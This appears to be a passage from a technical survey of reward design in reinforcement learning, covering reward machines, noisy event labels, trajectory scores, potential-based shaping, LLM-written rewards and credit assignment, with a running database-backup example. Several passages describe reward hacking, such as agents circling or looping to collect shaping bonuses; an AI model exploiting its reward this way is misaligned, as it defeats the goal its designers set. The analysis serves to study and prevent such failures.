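One of their tests was a slot machine that paid out only if the agent pulled arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. An agent without memory settles on one arm and earns nothing. L* did much better than state merging, because the agent can easily carry out any sequence of pulls the algorithm needs to test. In a five-by-five grid where a robot's moves often failed, L* did badly when the robot earned rewards for picking fruit only after cleaning up all the stains. State merging got stuck when the robot had to move right twice before picking. These experiments ran for 25 million steps, which is a lot for such a small grid. Gaon and Brafman think the main need is better exploration, since an agent that has found one rewarding history tends to repeat it and so collects little evidence about other histories.

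Most methods for learning reward machines need someone to choose the events in advance. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) presents a method that doesn't. It looks for reward conflicts, where the same state, action and next state produced different rewards. The two deletions in the database, with rewards of −20 and +10, conflict if the state leaves out the backup. An integer program assigns a machine state to every step so that no conflict remains. The method starts with two machine states and adds another whenever no assignment works. Two are enough for the database, and the backup is the step that switches between them.

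This approach assumes that rewards have no random variation. If the benefit of deleting the table varies between 8 and 12 with the price of storage, two deletions that both followed a backup could have rewards of 9.3 and 10.8. The method would treat these rewards as a conflict and add memory to explain a difference that is only noise.

Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an expanded version of a 2022 conference paper, deal with this by letting each machine transition output a probability distribution over rewards. The agent must know a limit $\epsilon$ on how far a reward can stray from its average. A machine fits the data if every observed reward $r_i$ is close enough to the average $\mu_i$ that the machine assigns to that step:

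$$|r_i - \mu_i| \le \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 2$, an average of 10 fits both 9.3 and 10.8, but no single average fits both 10 and −20, so the backup still needs its own machine state. When a new run contradicts the machine, the algorithm first tries to shift the averages. If that fails, it looks for the smallest new machine that fits.

The new algorithm was tested on two tasks, ten times each. In one, an agent had to fetch equipment, find ore and sell it at a fluctuating price. The new algorithm found the best policy faster than a method that replayed each surprising run 20 times and averaged the results. An earlier algorithm for noise-free rewards kept building bigger machines until it ran out of time. In the other task, which involved farming, exact repeats of a run were so rare that the averaging method stalled, while the new algorithm again found the best policy. With noise-free rewards,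 all three did equally well.

The proof that the algorithm converges requires the noise in rewards to be narrow enough not to hide real differences between their averages. Suppose one transition's rewards range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.15, but a single interval covers both ranges, so the algorithm may never tell the two transitions apart.

### When the event labels are wrong

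A reward machine tracks the past only through its event labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the event detectors never fail, which they admit is unrealistic for many real problems.

Suppose the backup command fails silently with probability $q$, but the labelling function reports "backup made" every time. The machine then outputs −1 and +10 for backing up and deleting, a total of 9. The true average is lower, because a deletion without a working backup is worth −20:

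$$-1 + 10(1-q) - 20q = 9 - 30q$$

With a failure rate of 10%, the true average is 6. Above 30%, the agent would do better to stop immediately. Its training reward is 9 whatever the failure rate, so more training cannot reveal the problem.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns a reward machine from uncertain labels, such as those from a robot's sensors. It prioritises explaining the histories with the most certain labels. Parac (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, reports that Prob-IRM performs about as well as methods with handcrafted machines and better than recurrent neural networks that summarise the history. But the method needs some indication of which labels to doubt. If a detector reported with full confidence that a failed backup had succeeded, the method would probably accept the wrong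 label.

Other researchers try to avoid hand-written labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces them with logical conditions that the machine checks against the environment's state. It therefore needs no separate labelling function, but the state must still contain the relevant facts. *RM-VLM* (2026) aims to build reward machines from plain-language task descriptions and to recognise the machines' events in images.

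Even when the labels are correct, the reward can be wrong because the designer forgot to penalise a harmful side effect. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines in general do not solve this problem.

### Scoring the whole run

For some goals, no short summary of the past is enough. A robot that should visit as many different squares as possible on a grid of 400 has to remember which ones it has visited, and there are about $10^{120}$ possible sets of visited squares. The designer can instead assign a score $F(\tau)$ to the whole trajectory $\tau$, rather than a reward to each step. The agent then maximises the average score, $\mathbb{E}[F(\tau)]$.

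An arbitrary score of this kind is hopeless to optimise, so researchers look for scores with some structure. They start from the marginal gain, which is how much a step $v$ adds to a set of steps $A$:

$$F(v \mid A) = F(A \cup \{v\}) - F(A)$$

A score is submodular if adding a step to a set of steps never raises the score by more than adding it to a subset of that set would. Suppose an agent can store several copies of a table, the data is worth 100, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of being lost. One copy is worth 90 on average, two are worth 99 and three are worth 99.9, so the first copy adds 90, the second 9 and the third 0.9. With a fixed score of 90 per copy, three copies would score 270, which is more than the data is worth.

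A score is supermodular if the inequality is reversed, so that a step adds at least as much to the larger set as to the smaller one. For example, a deletion adds −20 on its own but +10 after a backup.

Prajapat and colleagues train agents on submodular scores by rewarding each step with its marginal gain given the run so far. Bowling and colleagues used the same construction for general goals, rewarding each step with the change in utility. The training program needs a record of the run to calculate these rewards, but the policy does not always need one. If the environment is deterministic, the starting state is fixed and the state includes the time, then some policy without memory does as well as any policy with it, because the agent's plan already determines what it will have done by each moment. When chance affects the outcome, a policy without memory can do worse because it cannot adapt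 to what happened earlier.

Even submodular scores are hard to optimise. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible score on every task, even when the environment is deterministic. However, if the agent can move almost reliably from any state to any other in one step, their algorithm guarantees about 63% of the best score.

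### Global RL

De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024), in *Global Reinforcement Learning*, handle submodular and supermodular scores together, and they solve the problem as a series of ordinary ones. In a deterministic environment, the method works as follows:

1. Start with any trajectory $\tau_1$.
2. Give each step a fixed reward, chosen so that the rewards add up to the true score for the current trajectory and to no more than the true score for every other one.
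3. Find the best trajectory for these fixed rewards with a standard planning algorithm.
4. Repeat from the new trajectory until the score stops improving.

The score never gets worse. If $m_k$ is the total of the fixed rewards in round $k$, then

$$F(\tau_{k+1}) \ge m_k(\tau_{k+1}) \ge m_k(\tau_k) = F(\tau_k)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the fixed rewards never overestimate a trajectory, and the other because the planner picked the trajectory with the highest total.

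The method may still miss the best run, as the database example shows. For simplicity, the example treats each run as the set of actions in it, whereas De Santi and colleagues use pairs of a state and a time. If the method starts from "stop at once", it gives each action the score it would have alone, −1 for the backup and −20 for the deletion. Backing up and deleting then totals −21, so the planner chooses to stop, and the next round is identical. If the method starts from "back up, then delete", the fixed rewards give that run its true total of 9, and the planner keeps it. The result therefore depends on the starting point. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a backup flag solves the same problem exactly, so a global score is worth using only when the necessary memory would be too large.

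How far the result can fall short depends on how strongly the steps interact, which De Santi and colleagues measure by a number $k$ between 0 and 1 called the curvature. For a submodular score, $k$ is the largest share of its stand-alone worth that a step can lose when all the other steps are present. With two copies of the table, a copy is worth 90 alone and 9 beside the other, so $k = 0.9$. After one round, the method's shortfall is at most $k$ times the best possible score, which guarantees at least 10% of the best here. For a supermodular score, the shortfall is at most

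$$\frac{2k - k^2}{1 - k}$$

times the best score, where $1 - k$ is the smallest ratio of a step's worth alone to its worth with all the others. This bound exceeds 1 once $k$ is above about 0.38, and a guarantee of losing no more than everything is empty. That point comes when some step is worth about 1.6 times as much in company as alone. Both guarantees also require that adding a step never lowers the score. The database example fails this condition, because a deletion without a backup does lower it.

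A better algorithm could not remove the difficulty in general. De Santi and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, then for any $k$ there are scores with a submodular part and a supermodular part of curvature $k$ for which no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1 - k$ of the best score, or 10% when $k$ is 0.9.

These are worst cases, and the method did much better in experiments. De Santi and colleagues tested it on three tasks in a 400-state grid: choosing where to take measurements, visiting combinations of places that are worth more together, and exploring while avoiding unsafe areas. It clearly beat the best policy for a simple sum of stand-alone scores on every task, and it came close to the optimum on the measurement task. However, the designer had to supply the score for every trajectory and the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually has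 to discover.

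## How can intermediate rewards be added without changing the goal?

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published an experiment in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle to a goal. To speed up learning, they gave it an extra reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected the extra reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

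Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses an example with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move before the one into the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. Without discounting, another round trip always adds 1 to the total, so finishing is never the best choice.

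*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows the same failure in a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The agent received an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes, it got worse at reaching the goal because it had found a loop in which it could keep collecting the extra reward.

### Charging for lost ground

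In Klassen's example, the designer can fix the problem by subtracting 3 from the reward for every backward move. A round trip then earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, which is what two wasted moves should earn.

The general method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state. The agent's extra reward for a step is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted:

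$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding $F$ to the task reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. The proof only requires adding up the bonuses over a run. For three steps, the discounted total is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big]$$

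Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. A run of $T$ steps leaves only

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 at the end of the run, the first term disappears. It also disappears in a run without end, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did. The same sum works from any state, so for every policy $\pi$

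$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q'$ is the value with shaping. All actions in a state lose the same amount, and the best one stays the best. The equation holds for poor policies as well as optimal ones, so shaping preserves the ranking of imperfect policies too. That is the stricter standard that Skalse and Abate use.

### When other bonuses are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary if the designer assumes nothing about the environment. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may then make a suboptimal policy optimal. In a particular environment, many other bonuses do no harm.

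Suppose the database agent gets a bonus of 0.5 for backing up and no other bonus. No choice of potentials produces this, because potentials would add the same total on every route to the end of the run, while this bonus adds 0.5 if the agent backs up first and 0 if it goes there directly. The bonus is harmless here, since backing up and then deleting now earns 9.5 and is still the best run. But if a deletion after a backup earned only 0.7 instead of 10, that run would be worth −0.3 without the bonus, and the agent should stop at once. The bonus raises that run's total to 0.2 and makes it the best run.

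Without discounting, if a bonus is not a difference in potentials, there are two routes between the same two states with different total bonuses. In some tasks, the true rewards favour the route with the smaller total bonus, but by less than the difference between the bonuses, so adding the bonuses makes the worse route score higher.

### The ideal potential

At the end of the first section, a designer replaced the database agent's reward of −1 for backing up with +9, a bonus of 10. Backing up and then stopping earned 9, although it was truly worth −1. A potential of 10 for the state with a backup, and 0 for the other states, adds the same bonus but subtracts it when the run ends. Backing up still earns 9, but deleting afterwards earns 10 − 10 = 0, and stopping afterwards earns 0 − 10 = −10. The totals are 9 for backing up and deleting and −1 for backing up and stopping, the same as under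 the original rewards.

The designer can even use the optimal value of each state as its potential. These values are 9 at the start, 10 after the backup and 0 at the end.

| Step | Task reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | −1 | 10 − 9 = +1 | 0 |
| Delete at once | −20 | 0 − 9 = −9 | −29 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 − 9 = −9 | −9 |
| Delete after the backup | +10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
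| Stop after the backup | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

All four runs now total 9 less than before, so their order is the same. The individual steps look very different, however. The two right moves earn 0 and every mistake earns a negative reward equal to its cost. These are the optimal advantages, and the definition of value explains why:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{*}(s')\big] - V^{*}(s) = Q^{*}(s,a) - V^{*}(s) = A^{*}(s,a)$$

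(If chance affects the next state, a single shaped reward can differ from the advantage, but the average is the same.)

The myopic agent in the first section compared −1 for backing up with 0 for stopping, so it stopped. With the shaped rewards, it compares 0 with −9 and backs up, then compares 0 with −10 and deletes. It still considers only the immediate reward, but the potential makes that reward reflect the value of later steps.

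This works only because the potential is accurate. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the state with a backup a potential of −5 and the other states 0. Backing up then earns −6, so the myopic agent stops. An agent that maximises the whole return still backs up, because deleting afterwards earns 15 and the total is still 9. The theorem applies to this second agent, so a bad potential can mislead it only temporarily.

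Calculating the optimal values means solving the task, so designers have to approximate them. Klassen describes two approximations that Ng and colleagues tested. One is for a grid in which each step costs 1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise goes in a random direction. There the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is a rough estimate of the remaining cost. In the other grid, the agent has to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. If $n$ is the number of these five subgoals it has reached and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to go straight to the goal, the potential is

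$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

The state has to include the flags that the agent has already picked up, since the potential depends on them.

With the value $V^{\pi}$ of the current policy as the potential, the average shaped reward is the ordinary advantage $A^{\pi}$. (Whether people's ratings of single actions are estimates of an advantage is a question for a later section.)

### Three conditions

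The potential must be 0 at the end of a run. Suppose the designer of the database agent gives every final state with a backup a potential of 10, because the backup still exists after the run. The agent then never loses the bonus for backing up, so backing up and stopping earns 9 again. This repeats the original mistake. Without discounting, any potential works if all final states share it, because it adds the same constant to every run. With discounting, however, a shared potential other than 0 counts for more in short runs than in long ones.

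The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the return, which means it can penalize progress. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of 100 loses 1 at every step. If it moves to a state with a potential of 100.5, it gets 0.99 × 100.5 − 100, or about −0.5. The penalties cancel over the run, but they can still disrupt learning.

In a 2023 study of a simulated humanoid robot, Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, found that the discounted bonus made training unstable. They used the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead, while the learning algorithm kept its discount factor of 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up the strict guarantee. The intermediate potentials no longer cancel exactly, and each state along the way leaves a small remainder:

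$$(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is like giving the agent a reward of about 1% of a state's potential for each step it spends there.

The potential may change during training, for example because a model is learning it. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

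$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The terms still cancel because the potential added when the agent enters a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves. If the program instead looked up a new potential when the agent left, the difference between the two would stay in the total.

### How much can shaping help?

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect as choosing suitable initial values for a learning algorithm that stores its values in a table. He compared two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives only the task reward but starts with a value for every action in a state that is higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, the two agents make identical updates to their values throughout training.

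In the database example, the potentials are again 9, 10 and 0. The agent without shaping starts with a value of 9 for every action before a backup and 10 for every action after one. If it backs up, it receives −1 and reaches a state worth 10. The total of 9 matches its estimate, so the estimate doesn't change. If it stops at once, it receives 0 where it had estimated 9, an error of −9. The agent with shaping starts with values of 0 and receives 0 for backing up and −9 for stopping, so its errors are also 0 and −9.

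The two agents' values differ only by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state. Most methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between the actions' values, so with these methods both agents choose each action with the same probability.

Shaping therefore adds only what the designer knew in advance, with no information about how the run will turn out. It also leaves the true advantages unchanged, because $\Phi(s)$ cancels when one subtracts the value of the state from the value of the action. An agent that already knew its exact advantages would gain nothing from shaping, since the benefit comes from making them easier to estimate.

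Poorly chosen initial values can also slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because the agent keeps trying options whose values it has not yet corrected. The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy does not limit how long the agent takes to learn it.

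For small problems, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values instead of shaping the reward. The equivalence between the two is less useful in a continuous environment, where there is no table of values to fill in, so shaping may still be worthwhile there.

### Preserving a bad goal

Shaping preserves the goal that the designer wrote down, including any mistakes in it. Suppose the user wants a safe copy and the original table left alone, but the task reward gives +10 for deleting the original. Potentials calculated from this reward guide the agent towards deletion, so it will probably learn to delete the table sooner than it would without them. If a faulty event label makes the reward function count failed backups as successful, shaping won't correct that either.

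Potential-based shaping prevents the agent from profiting from the bonus, but the agent can still exploit the task reward itself. Researchers sometimes describe the method as a protection against reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want, but it only protects against hacking that exploits the bonus.

### Evidence from a humanoid robot

Jeon and colleagues tested whether potentials help in a complex system, since most earlier successes came from grid worlds and other simple tasks. Their robot had to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. The basic reward measured how well it did so and penalised jerky movements, high torques and falls. They added three terms that encouraged the robot to stay upright, keep its body at a height of 0.60 metres and move its legs symmetrically. One version added the values of these terms to the reward at every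 step, and the other added only the changes in them.

They trained each version ten times, along with a version that had only the basic reward. All three reached similar performance. The version with potentials learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, but differed most clearly in consistency. The variance between its ten runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct bonuses and 2.025 for the basic reward alone.

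Potentials also made the bonuses easier to tune. The team varied the weight of each term from a tenth of its normal value to ten times that value. This made little difference to performance on the basic reward when the bonuses were given as potentials, but when large bonuses were added directly, the robot collected them at the expense of the task. The bonus for staying upright hurt performance most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

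The theorem implies that a potential shouldn't affect which gait is best. But robots trained on the basic reward alone often ran with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of bonus corrected this, probably because training stops at a good policy rather than an optimal one, and shaping influences which one the agent finds. Jeon and colleagues had also given up the exact guarantee by changing the discount.

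### Potentials from vision-language models

Designing a potential takes expertise, so researchers have begun to get potentials from pretrained models. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a model that processes images and text a short description of the goal and pairs of images from a simulated robot's runs, and the model picked the image in each pair that was closer to the goal. They then trained a smaller model on these choices to score individual images, and used the scores as potentials. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, but the agent also gave up its potential there, so Müller and Kudenko kept the potentials below 0.9 to leave it a net gain.

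They tested the method on seven tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, with five training runs per task. The judgments were 48% to 75% accurate, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same image. Still, the agents learned faster than with the task reward alone on the five tasks where the judgments were better than chance, and slightly faster on the other two.

A method that adds similar scores directly to the reward did about as well as potentials on two of the five tasks, but on the other three its errors led agents to worse policies. With potentials, the same kind of error caused a delay at worst.

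In a further test, on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran each setting 20 times. Learning sped up once accuracy reached about 60%. When every label was wrong, the agent fell behind at first but eventually learned the task and did better than agents without shaping. They suggest that the wrong potentials made it explore more. The guarantee depends on the task reward being correct, and in these simulated tasks the simulator always detects whether the robot has succeeded.

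Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, apply a similar idea to language agents that carry out household tasks and science experiments in text. They asked a pretrained model how far the agent had got, instead of training a process reward model to score the steps. For each task, they used one successful run to draw up a list of milestones with values from 0 to 1, and the model picked the furthest milestone the agent had reached. Across seven models, accuracy averaged 75% at picking the milestone and 93% at deciding which of two situations was further along.

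Zhao and colleagues then trained three agents in both environments, with three runs each. In all six cases, the agents succeeded more often than agents trained only on the final outcome. The gains ranged from 3 to 8 percentage points and averaged 5.

They gave up the guarantee on purpose. If the intermediate potentials cancel, two runs with the same outcome can get the same total even if one made steady progress and the other wandered. To make such runs score differently, they discounted the return more heavily than the bonus. But this can also make a failed run score higher than a successful one. Suppose the bonus has a discount factor of 1 and the return has one of 0.5. A run that reaches a potential of 0.8 on its first step, stays there and fails scores 0.8. A run that makes no visible progress until it succeeds on the fourth step, where it earns 1 for the outcome and 1 for the potential,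 scores only 0.25. With matching discount factors of 1 and a final potential of 0, the scores would be 0 and 1. The agents' higher success rates suggest that this was not a serious problem in these two environments, but it could be one in others.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function itself, as code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13 simulated environments, mostly with ten runs per method and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the main model. In one task, an agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without extra rewards and in 58.3% with rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points.

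One of the failures closely resembles the bicycle example. The model gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles to collect it and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. In easier tasks, the extra rewards could lower performance. In a small room with lava, the success rate was 64.4% without them and 38.2% with them.

Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its code up to three times after short training runs. Each time, it received the agent's results and warnings about likely faults, such as a high reward with a low success rate. Success on the task with the key rose to 97.6%.

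The revisions may account for little of the improvement. In a later comparison, each model received a full description of the environment and a list of common mistakes before its first attempt. Haiku's single attempts reached 79.2%, and those of two stronger models reached 91.1% and 99.5%. Across three models and two tasks, none of the differences between revised and unrevised rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A clear description and a stronger model seem to prevent many of the failures, though the resulting bonuses still carry no guarantee.

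The warning about high reward and low success also had problems. It needs a separate measure of success, and in running tasks without one, it gave false alarms that led the model to remove useful parts of the reward.

### Why designers still use other bonuses

The guarantee for potential-based rewards concerns the optimal policy, which an agent may never get close to. In the task with the key, hand-written bonuses raised the success rate from 2.3% to 100%, even though they weren't potential-based. A designer who can watch the agent and count its successes may care more about that result than about the guarantee.

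A loop that earns repeated bonuses isn't always harmful. Harutyunyan and colleagues rewarded an agent that was balancing a pole on a cart for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. To keep collecting this bonus, the agent has to keep the pole up, which was already the goal. The direct bonus did much less damage there than in the grid, although it did put a perfectly still pole at a disadvantage, because that earned no bonus.

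Another reason is that people often know which actions are good but not how good each state is. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent then repeats it, the change in potential is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no added reward for the first action.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way around this, in which the agent learns a potential for each state and action from the expert's rewards while it learns the task. They claimed that the optimal policy would not change if all these potentials started at 0. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is wrong. At each step, the agent's values are off by the current potential, not the initial one. The current potential differs between actions,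 so it can change which action looks best.

A test in a two-by-two grid, where an expert rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal, confirmed the flaw. Across 50 runs, agents using the method did not settle on the best route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back when choosing an action fixed this. But with the correction, good advice made the agent learn more slowly than no advice.

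Behboudian and colleagues suggest leaving the reward unchanged. Their agent learns the value of the task and the value of the advice separately, and combines them only when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice falls to 0 during training, so the final policy depends only on the task. Agents using this method learned faster with good advice and recovered from bad advice. However, the researchers chose how quickly the weight fell to suit each case, making it fall ten times more slowly for the good advice than for the bad. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess the right speed.

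## How can a late outcome be traced back to the steps that produced it?

Potential-based shaping gives useful feedback at each step only if somebody can say in advance how good each state is. Often nobody can, and the only reliable information is how the run ended. A program that wins a game of chess has made many decisions, and the result doesn't show which of them deserve the credit. Marvin Minsky described this as the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961).

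The database agent faces a small version of this problem. If it makes a backup and then stops, the run fails, but the backup may still have been the right first step.

### Waiting for the result or predicting it

The simplest method waits until the run is over and treats the return that followed each state as a sample of that state's value. This is Monte Carlo estimation. After each run, the estimate for every visited state moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the return that followed:

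$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[G_t - V(s_t)\big]$$

Suppose the database agent deletes half the time after a backup and otherwise stops. Under the original rewards, the return from backing up is either +9 or −1, which averages 4. Each sampled return is an unbiased estimate of that average, but the standard deviation is 5, so even the average of 100 runs would typically be off by about 0.5. In a longer run, every later choice and chance event adds to the variation, even if it is unrelated to the step being evaluated.

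Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in 1988, doesn't wait for the end. After each step, it compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the agent already knows that the state with a backup is worth 5, every backup gives −1 + 5 = 4, whatever the agent does next, so the later coin toss adds no noise. But if the estimate for that state is still 0, every backup gives −1, and making one looks worse than stopping at once. Temporal-difference learning therefore has less variance than Monte Carlo estimation, but it is biased for as long as the estimates are wrong.

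One-step temporal-difference learning can be slow. Suppose a run has ten steps, a reward of 1 at the end and estimates that all start at 0. The first run changes only the estimate for the last state. The second can also change the estimate for the state before it, and so on, so the first state's estimate doesn't change until the tenth run.

Eligibility traces speed this up. The algorithm keeps a trace for each state, a number that rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and is then multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. Each error updates every state in proportion to its trace. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the first state in the ten-step run gets 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the last state's update on the first run.

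The same idea gives an estimate of the advantage of a step, as a weighted sum of the errors that follow it:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the step's own error counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave $G_t - V(s_t)$, the actual return minus the value predicted beforehand. Values between 0 and 1 trade bias against variance.

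### Effects that discounting hides

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 500 steps later counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, of its original value. Suppose making a backup reduces the reward by 0.01 today and prevents a loss of 1 in 500 steps' time. The backup is plainly worth making, but its discounted benefit is smaller than the 0.01 penalty, so an agent that maximises the discounted return should skip it. No method of credit assignment can correct this, because the return itself gives the benefit almost no weight.

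Eligibility traces also fade, but unlike discounting, this slows learning without changing the goal, since later runs can still carry the information back to earlier states. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and no discounting, a state visited 50 steps before a prediction error gets about 0.5% of the update. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 restores the distant benefit to the return, along with the noise from all the steps in between.

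### Redistributing the return

For the rest of this section, the database agent gets a reward only at the end of a run, which is 1 if it deleted the table with a backup in place and 0 otherwise. At the start of a run, it backs up half the time, deletes a quarter of the time and stops a quarter of the time. After a backup, it deletes half the time and stops half the time. Its chance of success is therefore 0.25 at the start and 0.5 once it has a backup.

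RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and others published in 2019, moves the final reward to the steps that made it predictable. It trains a model on completed runs to predict the final return from the run so far. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

$$c_t = \hat{R}(s_{0:t}) - \hat{R}(s_{0:t-1})$$

With accurate predictions, the backup gets 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. Deleting afterwards gets +0.5, and stopping gets −0.5. In the successful run, the two credits and the initial prediction of 0.25 add up to 1, the reward the agent originally received at the end.

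In this example, the credits equal the temporal-difference errors computed with the true values, but the methods learn those values differently. RUDDER's model learns directly from final returns, so it doesn't have to pass information back one state at a time, and it can use earlier events that the current state leaves out. Until a run succeeds, however, it predicts 0 throughout and has no credit to distribute.

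Hindsight credit assignment, also from 2019, starts from the result and reasons backwards. It asks how much more often the agent took an action in runs that ended a certain way than it does in general. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a value:

$$P(\text{success} \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{success})}{P(a)}\; P(\text{success})$$

The agent backs up in half of all runs but in every successful one. The ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so backing up has a success rate of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is correct. The agent never deletes first in a successful run, so the ratio for deleting first is 0. An action taken equally often whatever the result has a ratio of 1, which leaves the estimate at 0.25.

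One success can therefore change the estimates for several actions, including those the agent did not take in that run. $P(a \mid \text{success})$ is hard to estimate in a large problem because the agent rarely sees the same state twice. The original method trains a separate model to estimate it.

### One credit for a whole run

Language models that act as agents by calling tools usually learn from the final result of a long run, which makes it hard to tell which steps produced that result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem. According to the survey, these runs commonly have from 10 to more than 100 turns and often exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

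A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each run's credit is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Every token in the run gets this same credit. Suppose a group of four runs matches the database agent's policy exactly. One run succeeds, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

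| Run | Reward | GRPO credit for each step | Credit from changes in state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up, then delete | 1 | +1.73, +1.73 | +0.25, +0.50 |
| Back up, then stop | 0 | −0.58, −0.58 | +0.25, −0.50 |
| Delete at once | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| Stop at once | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

GRPO rewards the backup in the top run and penalizes the same backup in the next one. The right-hand column instead uses the value of each state, estimated from the group. All four runs pass through the start and one succeeds, so that state is worth 0.25. Two runs pass through the state with a backup and one of them succeeds, so that state is worth 0.5. The backup therefore gets +0.25 in both runs, the difference between the two values.

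GRPO's credit is right on average. The two backups get an average credit of about +0.58 (0.25 divided by the standard deviation), so over many groups the agent would still learn to make backups. But the credit is noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the run. For a pass-or-fail reward and 100 turns, Zhang roughly estimates that the signal for each action is 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. The agent also learns nothing from a group whose runs all fail, since they all get a credit of 0.

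State values estimated from a group can be unreliable because they rest on very few runs. If both agents with a backup had stopped, that state would have been valued at 0 and the backup would have earned no credit. In a realistic task, most states occur in only one run, so there is nothing to average.

GiGPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, compares steps taken from matching observations. This helps with the step after the backup, where deleting gets +1 and stopping gets −1. But all four runs begin in the same state, and GiGPO compares the steps taken there by the runs' eventual returns, so the two backups still get +1.73 and −0.58. GiGPO then adds these step credits to GRPO's credits for whole runs.

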